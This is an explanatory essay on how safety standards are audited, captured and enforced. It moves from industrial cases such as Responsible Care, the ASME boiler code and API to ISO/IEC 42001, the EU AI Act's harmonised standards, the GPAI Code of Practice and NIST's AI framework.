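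Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. They estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per factory and tentatively put the benefits at $7,300, but warn that both figures are rough. The back-checkers might have started colluding with auditors if the experiment had lasted longer. Gujarat's regulator drew on the results when it rewrote its audit rules in 2015.

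This method needs a measurement that a second person can repeat. Pollution in waste water and the thickness of a steel plate can be measured again, but a management system is harder to check, since two honest auditors could interview the same managers and disagree about whether the firm takes risk seriously. Auditors of management systems could still be chosen at random and paid from a common fund. In every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited firm hired its own auditor, and AI companies with a December 2026 deadline for hiring auditors could easily copy that arrangement.

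### Do standards reduce harm?

Even an honest audit shows only that a firm follows the standard. To find out whether following it makes anyone safer, researchers have to separate the effect of the standard from existing differences between firms that adopt it and firms that don't.

A safety certificate can look more effective than it is if the factories that obtain it were already safer than average. Suppose certified factories have seven injuries a year, down from ten before certification, while the average uncertified factory has 14. Comparing seven with 14 would suggest that the certificate halves injuries. Economists use a method called difference-in-differences to compare changes over time instead. If similar factories without a certificate went from ten injuries to nine over the same period, the certified ones improved by three and the others by one, so the estimated effect is two fewer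 injuries a year.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's trade association started the Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member had to join the programme, whose codes contained more than 100 management practices but no pollution limits. Members assessed their own progress each year and did not need outside verification. A member of the association's board described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had expelled no one for falling short.

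King and Lenox published the best-known test of the programme, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, in 2000. They used US government records of toxic emissions between 1987 and 1996 from 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and type of production.

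Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. After 1990, members improved more slowly than other firms, by about 0.045 standard deviations a year. After the programme began, the yearly rate at which firms cut their total emissions rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members and about two for members.

These results don't prove that Responsible Care made its members worse. The gap in relative emissions was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, partly because few firms joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were. But King and Lenox found no sign that the programme had sped up its members' progress. They argued that without outside checks and penalties, a firm could use membership to improve its reputation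 while doing little.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger later estimated, in a 2013 paper, that the programme raised members' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants, but they also found that it reduced accidents by more than half. One possible reason for the difference is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours.

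The industry did change the programme. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative answered the criticism by citing a new management system and a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. King has since written in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance and need some outside threat to discipline their members. Nuclear operators had both, since their own institute carried out private inspections and the government could close a plant.

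### ISO 9001 and OHSAS 18001

Management system standards with outside certifiers have a somewhat better record. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) studied nearly 1,000 Californian companies and compared those that adopted ISO 9001, the quality management standard, with similar ones that didn't. They matched companies partly on earlier injury costs, which reduces the risk of crediting the standard with differences that already existed.

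Companies that adopted ISO 9001 were much less likely to go out of business, and their sales and payrolls grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but total injury costs did not. The safety result is modest, though ISO 9001 was meant to make products consistent, not to protect workers.

OHSAS 18001 was a standard for managing health and safety at work and the basis for today's ISO 45001. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with the US government's injury data for individual workplaces. Workplaces that were later certified already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones, so part of the difference between certified and uncertified workplaces came from safer firms choosing the standard.

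Viswanathan and colleagues then matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and used difference-in-differences to estimate the effect of certification itself. Certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20%, and cases serious enough for the worker to change jobs or have restricted duties by 24%. A buyer choosing a supplier can use both the earlier difference and the later improvement, because either way the certificate points to a safer workplace. A government deciding whether to make the standard compulsory should count only the improvement, which might be smaller among firms that didn't want to adopt the standard.

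Matching can't remove every difference between firms. A new manager who cares about safety might apply for the certificate and replace the old machines in the same year, and the study would count the effect of the new machines as an effect of the certificate. Employers also report their own injuries, so a firm that wants to look good could record fewer. The certification data came from some of the world's largest certifiers, which have an interest in the result. One certifier, Bureau Veritas, promotes the research in *Harvard study shows health safety management systems make safer workplace*.

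Lo, Pagell and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in an earlier study, *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (2014). They found that safety, sales growth and profitability at 211 listed US manufacturers all improved after certification, compared with what they would have expected without it. The gains were larger in complex operations where a problem at one step quickly affects the next. This makes the result more plausible, because an organised way of finding and fixing problems should help most in those operations. But these firms also chose when to seek certification.

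### Random inspections

The evidence on government inspections is stronger because some agencies choose workplaces at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson reported in *Science* in 2012 that random inspections in California reduced injuries by 9.4% and injury costs by 26%, with no detectable loss of jobs. Since the employers hadn't volunteered, the results couldn't be due to safer firms choosing to be inspected.

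Inspections can also affect sites that no inspector visits. *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections* studied inspections that the federal workplace safety agency assigned at random between 2001 and 2010. Each additional inspection at a company with several sites reduced the rate of injuries that kept people off work by 2.2% at the company's other sites over the next four years.

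## Keeping dominant firms from controlling the rule

Inspectors can only enforce the rule as written, and the companies they inspect often help to write it. A dominant company can steer a standard by supplying most of the experts, or just the first draft, since a committee tends to build on whatever text someone brings. It can also recruit people to vote, or propose a threshold that its own products already meet and a rival's don't. If the whole industry wants to avoid a strict rule, its members can agree on wording so vague that nobody can break it. NERC's policy on emergency procedures before the 2003 blackout had this weakness.

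Companies also have a good reason to be on the committee, since they have the test data, know which designs have failed, and can warn when a proposed limit can't be measured. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Standards and anti competitive behavior* (2011) argues that people with a financial interest can serve ethically if the committee is balanced and everyone discloses their interests and acts in good faith. This argument is strongest on technical questions. A boiler maker's engineers know how thick a plate must be to hold a given pressure, but they have no special authority on how much risk the neighbours should accept.

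### A letter about a boiler safety device

The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982) describes how only two people were needed to use the ASME boiler code against a competitor. Both companies involved sold low-water fuel cutoffs, which stop the fuel when a boiler's water gets too low, because a boiler that runs dry can explode. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for decades. Hydrolevel sold a rival cutoff with a time delay, and in early 1971 it won an important McDonnell & Miller customer, the Brooklyn Union Gas Company.

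John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T.R. Hardin, who worked for the Hartford boiler insurance company. James and Hardin then drafted a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code, and they worded it to get the answer no. McDonnell & Miller sent it in under another executive's name. ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, who wrote the reply and avoided showing it to the full subcommittee by treating it as "unofficial".

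The reply, sent on ASME's letterhead, warned that with a time delay, the water might fall to a dangerous level before the fuel stopped. A delay didn't necessarily create that danger, because a cutoff mounted high enough could still stop the fuel in time. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's device failed the code.

Hydrolevel complained in March 1972. By the time the subcommittee considered the complaint, James chaired the subcommittee, and he suggested part of ASME's reply. The reply said that the code didn't prohibit time delays, but it also "confirmed the intent" of the first letter, and Hydrolevel still struggled to find buyers. ASME investigated after a newspaper article in 1974 and cleared all its officials without discovering that James had helped write the original question. James revealed this himself when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel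 sued, and before the trial it sold for salvage value everything it owned except the lawsuit.

McDonnell & Miller's parent company and Hartford settled, while ASME fought the case and lost. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict by six votes to three. Five of the six justices reasoned that an organisation is liable for antitrust violations that people commit using the authority it appears to have given them, even if they act only for themselves. ASME wanted to be liable only for conduct it had approved. The court answered that, under that rule, ASME could avoid liability by knowing as little as possible about what its committees did.

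The dissenting justices pointed out that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone. One dishonest answer had exposed the non-profit to potentially crippling damages, because a successful antitrust plaintiff normally collects three times its losses. ASME eventually settled for $4.75 million. The court left room for honest judgments, noting that the case did not involve a challenge to a good-faith interpretation that was reasonably supported on safety grounds.

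### A packed vote on plastic pipe

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled on a packed vote in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). The National Fire Protection Association's electrical code allowed builders to use steel conduit, a tubing for electrical wires. A maker of plastic conduit proposed adding its product to the 1981 edition, and one of the association's expert panels agreed. The proposal then needed a simple majority at the 1980 annual meeting, where any member could vote.

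Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, and its allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote no. Allied Tube alone brought 155, including the wife of a sales director, and the group spent over $100,000 on memberships and attendance. The group's leaders told the recruits where to sit and directed their votes with walkie-talkies and hand signals. None of the recruits spoke against the proposal at the meeting. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 voted as instructed, the other voters favoured plastic by 390 to 164.

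The association's board rejected an appeal because the steel companies had not broken its rules, although they had got around them. A jury later found that the companies had unreasonably restrained trade. It put the plastic manufacturer's lost profits at $3.8 million, and the damages were tripled under antitrust law.

Allied Tube's main defence was that US law protects companies that jointly lobby the government, even when they hope to hurt a competitor. It argued that influencing the association was the best way to influence states and cities, because so many of them adopted the electrical code with little or no change. The court thought this argument had some force but rejected it by seven votes to two, because no government had given the association official authority and people with a financial interest were making its decisions. Following the association's rules was not a sufficient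 defence if those rules failed to stop such people from biasing the result.

The damages covered only sales lost because the code influenced buyers, not harm from governments adopting it. Allied Tube was partly sincere, since the jury found that it believed plastic conduit was unsafe. There was scientific evidence that the plastic could give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire, and the 1984 code allowed plastic conduit only in buildings under three storeys. The steel companies could have argued at the meeting, with evidence, that the plastic was unsafe.

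### What the 2004 law protects

Standards bodies complained that the threat of triple damages discouraged them from doing useful work. Congress responded with the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004, which treats standards bodies differently from the companies and experts that take part in their work. The table summarises the text published by govinfo, the government's online document service.

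| | Standards body | Companies and outside experts taking part |
|---|---|---|
| How courts judge their conduct | By its overall effect on competition | Under existing law, which treats some agreements as automatically illegal |
| Damages | Actual losses, if the body has notified the government | Up to three times the losses |
| Legal costs | The body can recover them if the claim was frivolous | No special protection |

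The first and third protections for standards bodies are automatic. But to limit damages, a body must notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission of its work within 90 days of starting it, as the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Implements the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004* (2004) explains. The act covers only bodies that write voluntary consensus standards, so a few companies that write a standard in private don't qualify. It also doesn't cover agreements to fix prices or divide up a market.

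If the Hydrolevel scheme happened today, ASME would owe only Hydrolevel's actual losses, provided it had notified the government. McDonnell & Miller and Hartford could still owe three times those losses. The larger penalty falls on those with a motive to cheat, but the standards body has less incentive to watch them, an incentive the court had considered important.

Antitrust law also protects competitors much better than it protects the public. Hydrolevel and the plastic manufacturer could sue because they had lost sales. If every producer is happy with a weak safety rule, there may be no injured competitor to bring a case.

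### The oil industry's standards before Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, a blowout at a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico caused an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig that killed 11 workers. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, had written many of the technical standards for offshore drilling. A presidential commission reported in January 2011 that API had played a "dominant role" in developing the industry's safety standards, according to Facing South's *The challenge of reforming the oil industry's safety culture* (2011). The commission concluded that API's reliability as a standard-setter was "compromised by its role as the industry's principal lobbyist and public policy advocate", as quoted by ThinkProgress.

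Industry representatives had told the commission that API's standards increasingly required only what almost every operator could already achieve. The Interior Department relied on those standards in its regulations, so the regulations had the same weaknesses. API had also resisted making some of its own advice compulsory. In 1993 it published a recommended practice for offshore safety management programmes, and the industry then opposed government proposals to require them.

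The regulator, the Minerals Management Service, was a poor check on any of this. It policed safety and also collected the government's income from drilling, which gave it a reason to promote more drilling. It also lacked money and technical expertise, according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*.

On the day of the report, API replied that the commission was "casting doubt on an entire industry based on its review of a single incident" (Van Ryan, 2011, *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements*). One accident can't show that all of API's standards were weak. But the commission based its criticism of API on many meetings with leading members of the industry, and the conflict between lobbying and writing safety rules would exist even without the blowout.

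The government changed more than the industry did. In October 2010 it made an updated edition of API's 1993 recommended practice compulsory. It also broke up the Minerals Management Service and gave safety, leasing and revenue collection to separate offices. The commission wanted the industry to consider a body like the nuclear operators' institute, though Scientific American's *Safety First* notes that this might need an antitrust exemption. Oil companies set up a Center for Offshore Safety in 2011, but they put it inside API. API still writes the standards, and in 2016 the government required companies to follow parts of API's standard for blowout preventers, the valves that seal a well in an emergency.

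The accident also weakened the argument that companies hold the necessary knowledge. The Los Angeles Times' *Safety seemed to be an afterthought before the BP oil spill* (2011) reports on a December 2011 review of the disaster. The review found that over 20 years the industry had reduced and outsourced its research, and had focused much more on exploration and production than on safety. Experts from an industry that hasn't studied a hazard may have little to teach a committee about it.

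### Microsoft's file format at ISO

Packing a ballot is harder at ISO, where a company has to win over many national bodies. The dispute over Office Open XML (OOXML), Microsoft's format for Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, showed that a large company could still try. ISO had approved a rival format, OpenDocument, in 2006, and some governments were considering whether to require open formats for their documents. In December 2006, Ecma, a standards body whose members are mostly companies, adopted Microsoft's format and sent it to ISO and the IEC through the fast-track process then in use. The document was over 6,000 pages long, and countries had five months to vote on it.

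In Sweden, more than 20 companies, many of them Microsoft partners, joined the national committee just before it voted in August 2007 to approve Microsoft's Office Open XML format. A Microsoft employee had offered partners marketing help in return for taking part. Microsoft said the offer was the employee's mistake and that the company had corrected it. The Swedish standards body cancelled the result because one company had voted twice, and Sweden abstained. Around ten countries also became participating members of the ISO/IEC committee in the months before the international ballot, and most of them supported the format.

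The draft still failed both of ISO's tests in September 2007. Only 53% of the participating members that voted supported it, short of the required two-thirds, and 26% of all votes were negative, just above the 25% limit. National bodies sent about 3,500 comments, many of them duplicates, and Ecma proposed roughly 1,000 responses. Delegates met in Geneva for five days in February 2008 and settled most of the responses in a single block vote, without discussing them individually. Countries could then change their votes, and the format passed with 75% support from participating members and 14% of all votes negative.

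Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed, and ISO and the IEC rejected the appeals that August. IBM, which lobbied hard against OOXML, had a commercial interest too, because it sold software based on OpenDocument. Microsoft could argue that publishing the details of its format helped other companies build compatible software. But countries had approved a cleaner "strict" version alongside one that kept old features, and Microsoft Office couldn't save files in the strict version until 2013.

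The failed first ballot forced many corrections, so the safeguards worked to some extent, but there was too little time to check those corrections. Under the adoption process that has since replaced the fast track, a document that needed so many technical changes could not skip the ordinary drafting stages.

### Who sits on the European AI committee

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and relies on harmonised standards for the details. JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, is writing these standards and doesn't publish a list of its members. For *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates lobbying, tried to compile one by searching LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, then adding people whom others had named in posts or conference biographies.

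It found 143 people:

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55%. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies and almost a quarter for American ones. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the list.

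The count is limited because Corporate Europe Observatory couldn't confirm every membership, and people who advertise their committee work on LinkedIn may differ from those who don't. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the membership at over 200, so the list missed at least a quarter of the members. The Commission nevertheless accepted that industry was in the majority. It called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards and said that far more civil society experts were taking part than in other areas of product safety.

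A year later, the European Commission gave a different account to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It cited a survey launched in March 2025 by the committee's own inclusiveness group, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The two results may be compatible, because consultants may have described themselves as independent in the survey. Counting them that way would lower industry's share of Corporate Europe Observatory's list from 55% to 38%. In its reply, the Commission didn't explain how the survey classified consultants or how many people answered it.

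The committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, told Corporate Europe Observatory that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profit groups, "even when the latter mobilise everything they can". The committee's secretariat didn't answer a request for a list of participants. CEN and CENELEC later told the Ombudsman that they had done more than usual to inform the public, through a website and a newsletter. Corporate Europe Observatory's report contains no reply from Microsoft or the other companies to its main allegations.

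The most serious allegation is that a multinational can join the national standards bodies of several countries and so have several voices on the committee. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who gave similar opinions and turned out to have the same manager. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them, so other members could easily miss the connection. An official on one national committee said that at most five people actually write the standards, so having time to draft may matter more than having a large share of the seats.

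Large companies haven't won every argument. According to another anonymous participant, American technology firms pushed the committee to use ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, to meet the law's requirement for a quality management system. The committee decided to go through it line by line and depart from it where necessary. The Commission rejected the standard for this purpose because it deals with risks to the organisation rather than risks to people's health, safety and rights. But the dispute delayed the work by more than a year, and a company that prefers no binding standard can benefit from delay.

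*Standardised bias* describes a deeper problem, which adding engineers would not solve. The committee lacks the legitimacy to decide for itself how much bias an AI system may have, but groups with opposing interests may never agree on an answer.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025, asking for the experts' employers, the consultants' clients and the meeting minutes to be made public. The Commission replied that draft standards aren't yet part of EU law, and that releasing working documents would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. It also warned that applying the conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its own advisers would exclude AI companies altogether. On November 25, 2026, the Ombudsman found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the standards properly (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*,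 2026). She still encouraged the Commission to push the standards bodies to be more open.

### Which remedies help

Balance rules, such as ANSI's limit on producers' seats, can stop one group from outvoting everyone else. They wouldn't have saved Hydrolevel, because James, a manufacturer, and Hardin, an insurer, would have counted as separate interests. Balance rules also have to cover every vote that counts. The expert panel approved plastic conduit, but the steel companies defeated it at a meeting open to all members. The National Fire Protection Association now requires 180 days of membership before people can vote at such meetings, which makes last-minute recruiting harder. On a committee like JTC 21, balance would require knowing each expert's employer and each consultant's clients.

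The EU funds groups representing consumers, workers, the environment and small firms to take part in standards work. The grants average about €4.2 million a year across standards on every subject, and the groups have no vote on the final text. They can still have real influence if only a few people do the drafting, since one funded expert who attends every meeting may achieve more than several voting members who rarely come. The small firms' group, for example, leads the JTC 21 working group that is drafting the standards on risk and quality management.

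Government members can also be outvoted, but they learn why the committee made each choice. This helps the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decide which parts of the ASME code to reject. The European Commission has seven officials registered with JTC 21 as observers. They comment on drafts but don't vote or write text, which leaves them freer to criticise the result. But governments can have their own interests, as the NSA did when it supplied a suspect random number generator to NIST, so their members should disclose and explain their proposals like everyone else.

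Publishing objections, with the names and employers of the people involved, takes little effort and would have made the Hydrolevel scheme much harder to carry out. It also gives a regulator a list of the arguments that lost the vote. Some experts may speak less freely in public, but a committee could publish written comments and affiliations while keeping its discussions private.

Appeals have a weaker record. Hydrolevel's complaint went back to a subcommittee chaired by the man who had helped to cause the problem. The fire association's board found that no rule had been broken, and the four countries that appealed over OOXML lost. An appeal is more useful if people outside the standards body decide it and can consider whether the process was fair as well as whether it followed the rules. Even then, it comes late, and a small company may already have lost its customers.

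A regulator's right to reject a standard is the best protection against a rule that suits the whole industry, because it doesn't depend on a competitor being harmed. When about a dozen European officials reviewed the draft AI standards in February 2025, one of their main concerns was the level of detail in the technical requirements. The Minerals Management Service could also have rejected API's standards, but it had too few experts to know when it should. A regulator also needs a credible substitute, or it may have to choose between a weak standard and none. The European Commission can write its own specifications for AI, but in February 2026 it said it had no plans to do so at that stage and might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

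## AI standards that ISO, European bodies and NIST have produced

In July 2026 the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI had 44 published standards and 48 in development, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities. JTC 21, the European committee, had 18 published and 35 in development. Most of the main standards define terms, describe how to measure something, or set out how companies should organise their work. None of them limits a model's capabilities the way the boiler code limits pressure.

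### ISO/IEC 42001 and related standards

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management system standard for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. Its first three clauses cover scope and definitions. The other seven set out the requirements, under the same headings as ISO 9001, so a company can run both systems together. The table applies these requirements to a company that sells software for ranking job applicants.

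| Clause | Main duty | What the company might do |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Identify its role, the people affected and the boundaries of the system | List applicants as affected people, and decide which products to include |
| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibility | Name a manager who can stop a release |
| 6. Planning | Assess risks and effects on people, choose controls and set objectives | Identify possible bias against older applicants and plan tests for it |
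| 7. Support | Provide money, competent staff and records | Train the staff who run the tests |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans and repeat the assessments | Test again before a major update |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Measure results, audit itself and report to top management | Check whether staff did the bias tests |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and their causes | Fix a biased model and the review that missed it |

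Most of the standard's substance is in clause 6. The company chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, estimates how likely and how serious each risk is, and decides which ones to reduce. It then compares its planned controls with the 38 in Annex A, such as recording where training data came from and giving staff a way to report concerns. It lists the controls it needs, and justifies any it leaves out, in a "statement of applicability".

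The standard leaves the choice of methods to the company. ISO/IEC (2023) write in the introduction that it "avoids specific guidance on management processes". Clause 4 requires every organisation to decide whether climate change is a relevant issue, which is common wording in ISO's management standards. The clause has no similar line about cyberattacks or biological weapons.

ISO/IEC 23894, from February 2023, adapts ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, to AI. Under ISO 31000, an organisation sets its criteria, identifies and evaluates its risks, treats the unacceptable ones and monitors the results. ISO/IEC 42005, from May 2025, explains how to carry out the impact assessment that 42001 requires. The hiring software company would describe the intended uses and foreseeable misuses of its product, identify who could be affected, and record the likely benefits and harms. Both documents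 are guidance, so certifiers don't issue certificates for them.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers. Their auditors must understand AI as well as auditing, and each audit must be long enough for the size and complexity of the company's AI work. This should make superficial audits less common, although the company still chooses and pays its certifier.

### What a certificate shows

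In January 2025 Anthropic announced that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. These certificates normally last three years, with shorter audits in between. A certificate is evidence that a company has assigned responsibilities, assessed its AI risks and kept records, but possibly in only part of its business, since the company chooses the scope. It doesn't include test results for any model. While it is valid, the company can release several more capable models without the certifier's approval.

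Suppose a developer's procedures require biologists to test whether a new model could help someone make a dangerous virus. An auditor can check that the tests took place, the right manager saw the results, and somebody followed up on any problems. The auditor wouldn't normally repeat the tests or judge whether the questions were difficult enough. If the developer had decided to accept a high risk, it could follow its procedures perfectly and still release a dangerous model.

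Research on workplace injuries suggests that management standards can improve safety. But factory managers can learn from minor injuries every year, while an AI developer may have few such incidents to learn from before a catastrophe.

### The European standards for high-risk AI

The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, and set a deadline of April 2025. *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reported in April 2025 that the work was behind schedule and would probably finish in 2026. The Commission updated its request in June 2025 and extended the deadline to August, but the standards bodies missed that too, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

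The definitions of risk help explain the Commission's objection to ISO/IEC 42001. The ISO/IEC standard defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad. The draft European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), defines it as the probability and severity of harm, including harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. If hiring software wrongly rejects disabled applicants, the company risks a lawsuit, but the applicants lose a chance of a job. ETUC (2024), the European trade union confederation, reported that the committee declined in 2024 to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and the IEC.

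In October 2025 the governing boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures. They allowed the committee to publish a standard without the final vote if it had passed the enquiry vote, and asked for small groups of active experts to finish the drafts. They had already postponed any new project that the Commission had not requested, according to ETUC (2025). CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that if a standard skips the final vote, the committee will deal with the enquiry comments in the next version. This saves months, but the committee may publish a standard without correcting a mistake that a country found in the draft.

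The first result was EN 18286, a standard on quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on July 12, 2026, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal in October, giving companies that follow it a presumption of conformity since October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert. It covers Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI to have procedures for areas such as design, testing, data and reporting serious incidents. BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) explains that a company already following ISO/IEC 42001 can use a comparison in the new standard to see what else the law requires.

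The other main standards are unfinished:

| Subject | Document | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | In legal effect since October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Enquiry draft, May 2026 |
| Logging (automatic record-keeping) | prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry draft, May 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development |
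| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | In development |
| Data quality and governance | prEN 18284 | In development |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development |

The committee has also rearranged some of the work. An earlier list from Portail Qualité had logging, transparency and human oversight in one document, and accuracy and robustness in another. The July 2026 list has a separate part for each of the first three, but its main drafts no longer include a general draft on accuracy and robustness.

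The draft on risk management covers the whole life of a product. The provider first sets criteria for acceptable risk. It then considers the intended use and foreseeable misuse, identifies hazards, estimates the risks, tests the system and adds controls. Finally, it judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable and keeps monitoring the product after it goes on sale. But the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels", which is like a boiler code that lets each manufacturer choose its own factor of safety as long as it explains the choice.

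The standard sets no limits on acceptable risk because it has to cover both exam marking and medical equipment, and because it is doubtful that the committee has the legitimacy to set them. The disadvantage is that two companies could follow the standard correctly and accept very different risks.

### The new dates for high-risk AI

The missing standards eventually delayed part of the law. The EU's "digital omnibus" on AI, a regulation of July 8, 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. It took effect on July 27, six days before most of those rules would have applied. The preamble to the omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives the late standards as one reason for a "compliance burden that is heavier than expected".

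| Type of high-risk AI | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products with their own safety laws, such as lifts | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The Commission originally proposed that the rules start once it confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, and no later than these dates. The final regulation has fixed dates, which gives companies more certainty. Further delays on the committee won't automatically postpone the law again, though legislators could still change the dates.

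The new schedule is tight. The logging standard reached its enquiry vote in May 2026, more than 15 months after its due date, and is scheduled for publication on May 30, 2027, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to legal effect. If the logging standard takes as long, it will have legal effect by about September 2027, three months before companies have to comply.

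In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes to EU standardisation law that aim to cut the average time to produce a standard from six years to four (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026). The changes would also let companies use interim documents to help show compliance, and let other standards organisations contribute. Even four years is a long time in AI. On that schedule, a standard requested when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 would arrive in March 2027.

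### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

The AI Act treats general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, separately from high-risk systems. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on them. Legislators added one during the negotiations, but the 2023 request to CEN and CENELEC did not cover it. The new duties were due to apply in August 2025, which left no time to write an ordinary standard, so the Act provided for a code of practice that companies could rely on until harmonised standards existed.

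The Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. They began in autumn 2024, took comments from about 1,000 participants on successive drafts, and published the final text on July 10, 2025. It was about two months late but took less than a year. By comparison, the first harmonised standard for high-risk AI took legal effect almost three and a half years after the Commission requested it.

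The experts could work quickly because they wrote the text themselves and no national body could block it in a vote. The process had fewer of the protections described earlier for consensus standards, such as balanced voting and formal appeals. Campaign groups complained that model developers had better access to the drafters, while some companies thought the code went beyond the law. Meta refused to sign it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

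That chapter applies to the most capable models, which the Act presumes to include those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. It names four risks that companies must always assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

For each one, a company has to say in advance what level of risk it would find unacceptable, normally in terms of what the model can do. It tests the model, adds safeguards and sends the AI Office a report that justifies the release. It usually also needs independent outside evaluators, though the code has exceptions, for example if the company can't find qualified ones.

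Parts of the code are still hard to interpret. Commitment 8 requires companies to assign four kinds of responsibility: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and checking that the system works. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from DG CNECT, the Commission's digital department, offers a legal interpretation and a checklist based partly on other safety-critical industries. Separating these responsibilities should mean that the manager who wants to release a model isn't the only person who decides whether it is safe.

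The Commission presents signing the code as a practical way to comply, but only a harmonised standard gives a company a presumption of conformity. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research. The Commission can still enforce the Act's duties for these models, and has been able to fine their providers since August 2026.

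### NIST's framework and "zero drafts"

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 on Congress's orders, but companies don't have to use it. Its 72 outcomes fall under four functions. *Govern* means setting policies and deciding who is responsible. *Map* means working out what a system is for, who it affects and what could go wrong. *Measure* means testing for those problems, and *manage* means deciding what to do about them.

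A hospital that wanted to use AI to prioritise emergency patients could apply NIST's AI Risk Management Framework by first deciding which doctors may overrule the software. While mapping the risks, it might find that the developer had little data on children. It could then measure the error rate for children separately and manage the problem by using the software only for adults. The framework would help the hospital ask these questions, but it wouldn't set an acceptable error rate.

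In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, which suggests more than 200 actions for managing 12 risks. The risks include easier access to information about biological weapons and help with cyberattacks.

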